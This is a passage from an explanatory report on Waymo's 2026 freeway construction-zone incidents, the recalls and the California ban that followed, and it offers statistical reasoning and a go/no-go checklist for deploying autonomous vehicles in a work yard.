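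Waymo replied that the events at the Route 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. On 30 November, the company was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

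The April and May events had different causes, at least in part. A repair that made cars obey signs at ramps, even if it worked perfectly, might not have prevented a car from driving between cones in the next lane. Testers should therefore vary the hazard after a repair, because repeating only the original incident would show little more than that the developer had fixed that one case. For freeway closures, they could use cones, barriers, signs and police cars, at different times of day and with other traffic close by.

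The published counts also do not show whether the June update made entries rarer, because they do not include how many closures the cars passed correctly. Eleven entries in 40 days could be an improvement if the cars encountered far more closures than in spring. A buyer should ask for both the number of entries and the number of closures passed correctly.

Another of Waymo's repairs is in doubt. In December 2025, the company recalled software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the repair failed, because most of the violations happened after it. Waymo's other November recall concerns a similar fault, in which cars fail to stay stopped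 for hand signals. It followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. When a developer finds a fault like this, testers should look for it wherever the robot has to wait. In the yard, that includes waiting for a worker who bends down behind a trailer.

### Why a good average does not settle a specific hazard

According to Nusca, Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. At the national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause roughly 200 injuries over that distance, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

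But an average can hide a severe danger in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a closed freeway lane, and human drivers are equally likely to crash on every mile. Suppose also that the driverless cars crash 82% less often than humans on ordinary miles, but 100 times as often beside closed lanes. Relative to human drivers, their overall crash rate is:

0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.19

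The company could still report 81% fewer crashes. These proportions are invented, but they show that the overall figure would barely change even if the cars were extremely dangerous to road crews.

Waymo's figures also stop in June, before the autumn events, and count only crashes. Even if they had covered the autumn, they would have left out the 11 entries, because none caused a collision. Under the yard's rules, each entry would count as a hazardous failure if people were working in the lane, even if nobody was hurt. With no collisions in 11 entries, the true collision rate could still be as high as 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. That limit is too low, because cars that enter the same closure on the same night are not independent trials.

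The company also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. This figure is more relevant to road workers, but someone crossing a street is in a very different position from someone repairing a freeway behind a row of cones.

The ban may lead to more crashes, because some passengers will now travel with human drivers, who crash more often on average. However, the overall figures do not show whether Waymo's advantage holds on freeways, and the road workers at risk gain nothing from the trips. The ban is also narrow, and Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets, where its record is much more relevant. A restriction like this is more sensible than withdrawing the whole permit or excusing a known fault because the average is good.

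### What remote staff could have done

Waymo's remote agents only respond to requests from the cars, so they cannot help a car that fails to recognise a construction zone and therefore sends no request. If a car recognises the zone but swerves into it to avoid another hazard, an agent's response will probably come too late, because at 60 miles an hour the car covers 80 metres in three seconds.

Waymo's June recall report does not mention remote staff, so it is unclear whether any of the cars in the spring events requested help or whether an agent gave bad advice. An investigator would need the logs of requests and answers to find out.

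People nearby may notice an error that the car does not detect. Barmann quotes a passenger who wrote in May that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" and left them feeling "utterly helpless". The yard's supervisor can stop a vehicle before it requests help, but only if the supervisor is watching. If the owner raises the number of vehicles per supervisor until the supervisor only has time to answer requests, the owner has removed this safeguard, even though the supervisor still has a stop button.

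### The yard's go/no-go checklist

The owner approves a setting only if it passes every row of the checklist, so a good result in one row cannot make up for a failure in another.

| Go only if | Doubt that remains | Who accepts the doubt | What withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driving software has run 3,000 hours in this setting without a hazardous failure | Another season may be harder | The owner | Four hazardous failures within 1,000 vehicle-hours |
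| The protective stop has passed 299 trials in this setting and the third party's unannounced trials | Workers may be harder to detect than dummies | The owner, after hearing from the workers | One missed stop |
| Every supervisor has completed the staged-failure trials | Supervisors may miss most real failures | The owner, because the target does not depend on them | Shifts without a qualified supervisor, or requests for help that take up more time than in the trial |
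| The stop control and the fallback have passed every fault test, and the vehicles have a second brake circuit | Some combinations of faults are untested | The owner, on the third party's advice | A vehicle that keeps moving after a stop command, or does not fall back safely when the link fails |
| The hazard list has no open entries | Nobody may have thought of some hazard | The owner, with the workers' objections on record | A near miss from a hazard that is not on the list |
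| The installed software, routes and staffing match the test records | Someone may change them without telling anyone | The site manager, who checks them every week | Any change without approval |

The owner should sign for each doubt by name and set a date to review it. Permission to deploy should expire after a year unless the owner renews it, so that anyone who wants to continue must show that the evidence is still good.

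The limit of four hazardous failures allows for bad luck. If the driving software fails on average once per 1,000 hours, it has a 2% chance of failing four or more times in 1,000 hours, or about a week of normal work. The limit would therefore cause roughly one false alarm a year. Software that fails once per 10,000 hours would almost never reach the limit.

A missed protective stop is serious enough to act on immediately, whether or not the supervisor prevents harm. A fleet that exactly meets the target has only a 4% chance of an injury-capable event in its first month, so an event that early would be good evidence that the fleet does not meet the target.

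The owner can often withdraw permission for one setting and keep the rest. After a problem with flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps while it developed a full remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Withdrawing only the yard vehicle that failed makes less sense, because the other nine run the same software. Seven Waymo cars, for example, entered construction lanes on the same day in May. If a yard vehicle drives at a worker at dusk, all ten should stop working at dusk until engineers know the cause, and they should stop altogether if the same fault could occur at noon.

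If a fault returns after a repair, the developer's assurance is no longer enough to restart the vehicles in that setting. The third party should choose new tests for the repair, and the owner should restore permission in steps, starting with one vehicle and an attendant. Anyone in the yard should be able to halt the fleet, but if permission has been withdrawn, both the owner and the third party should have to sign before the fleet restarts.
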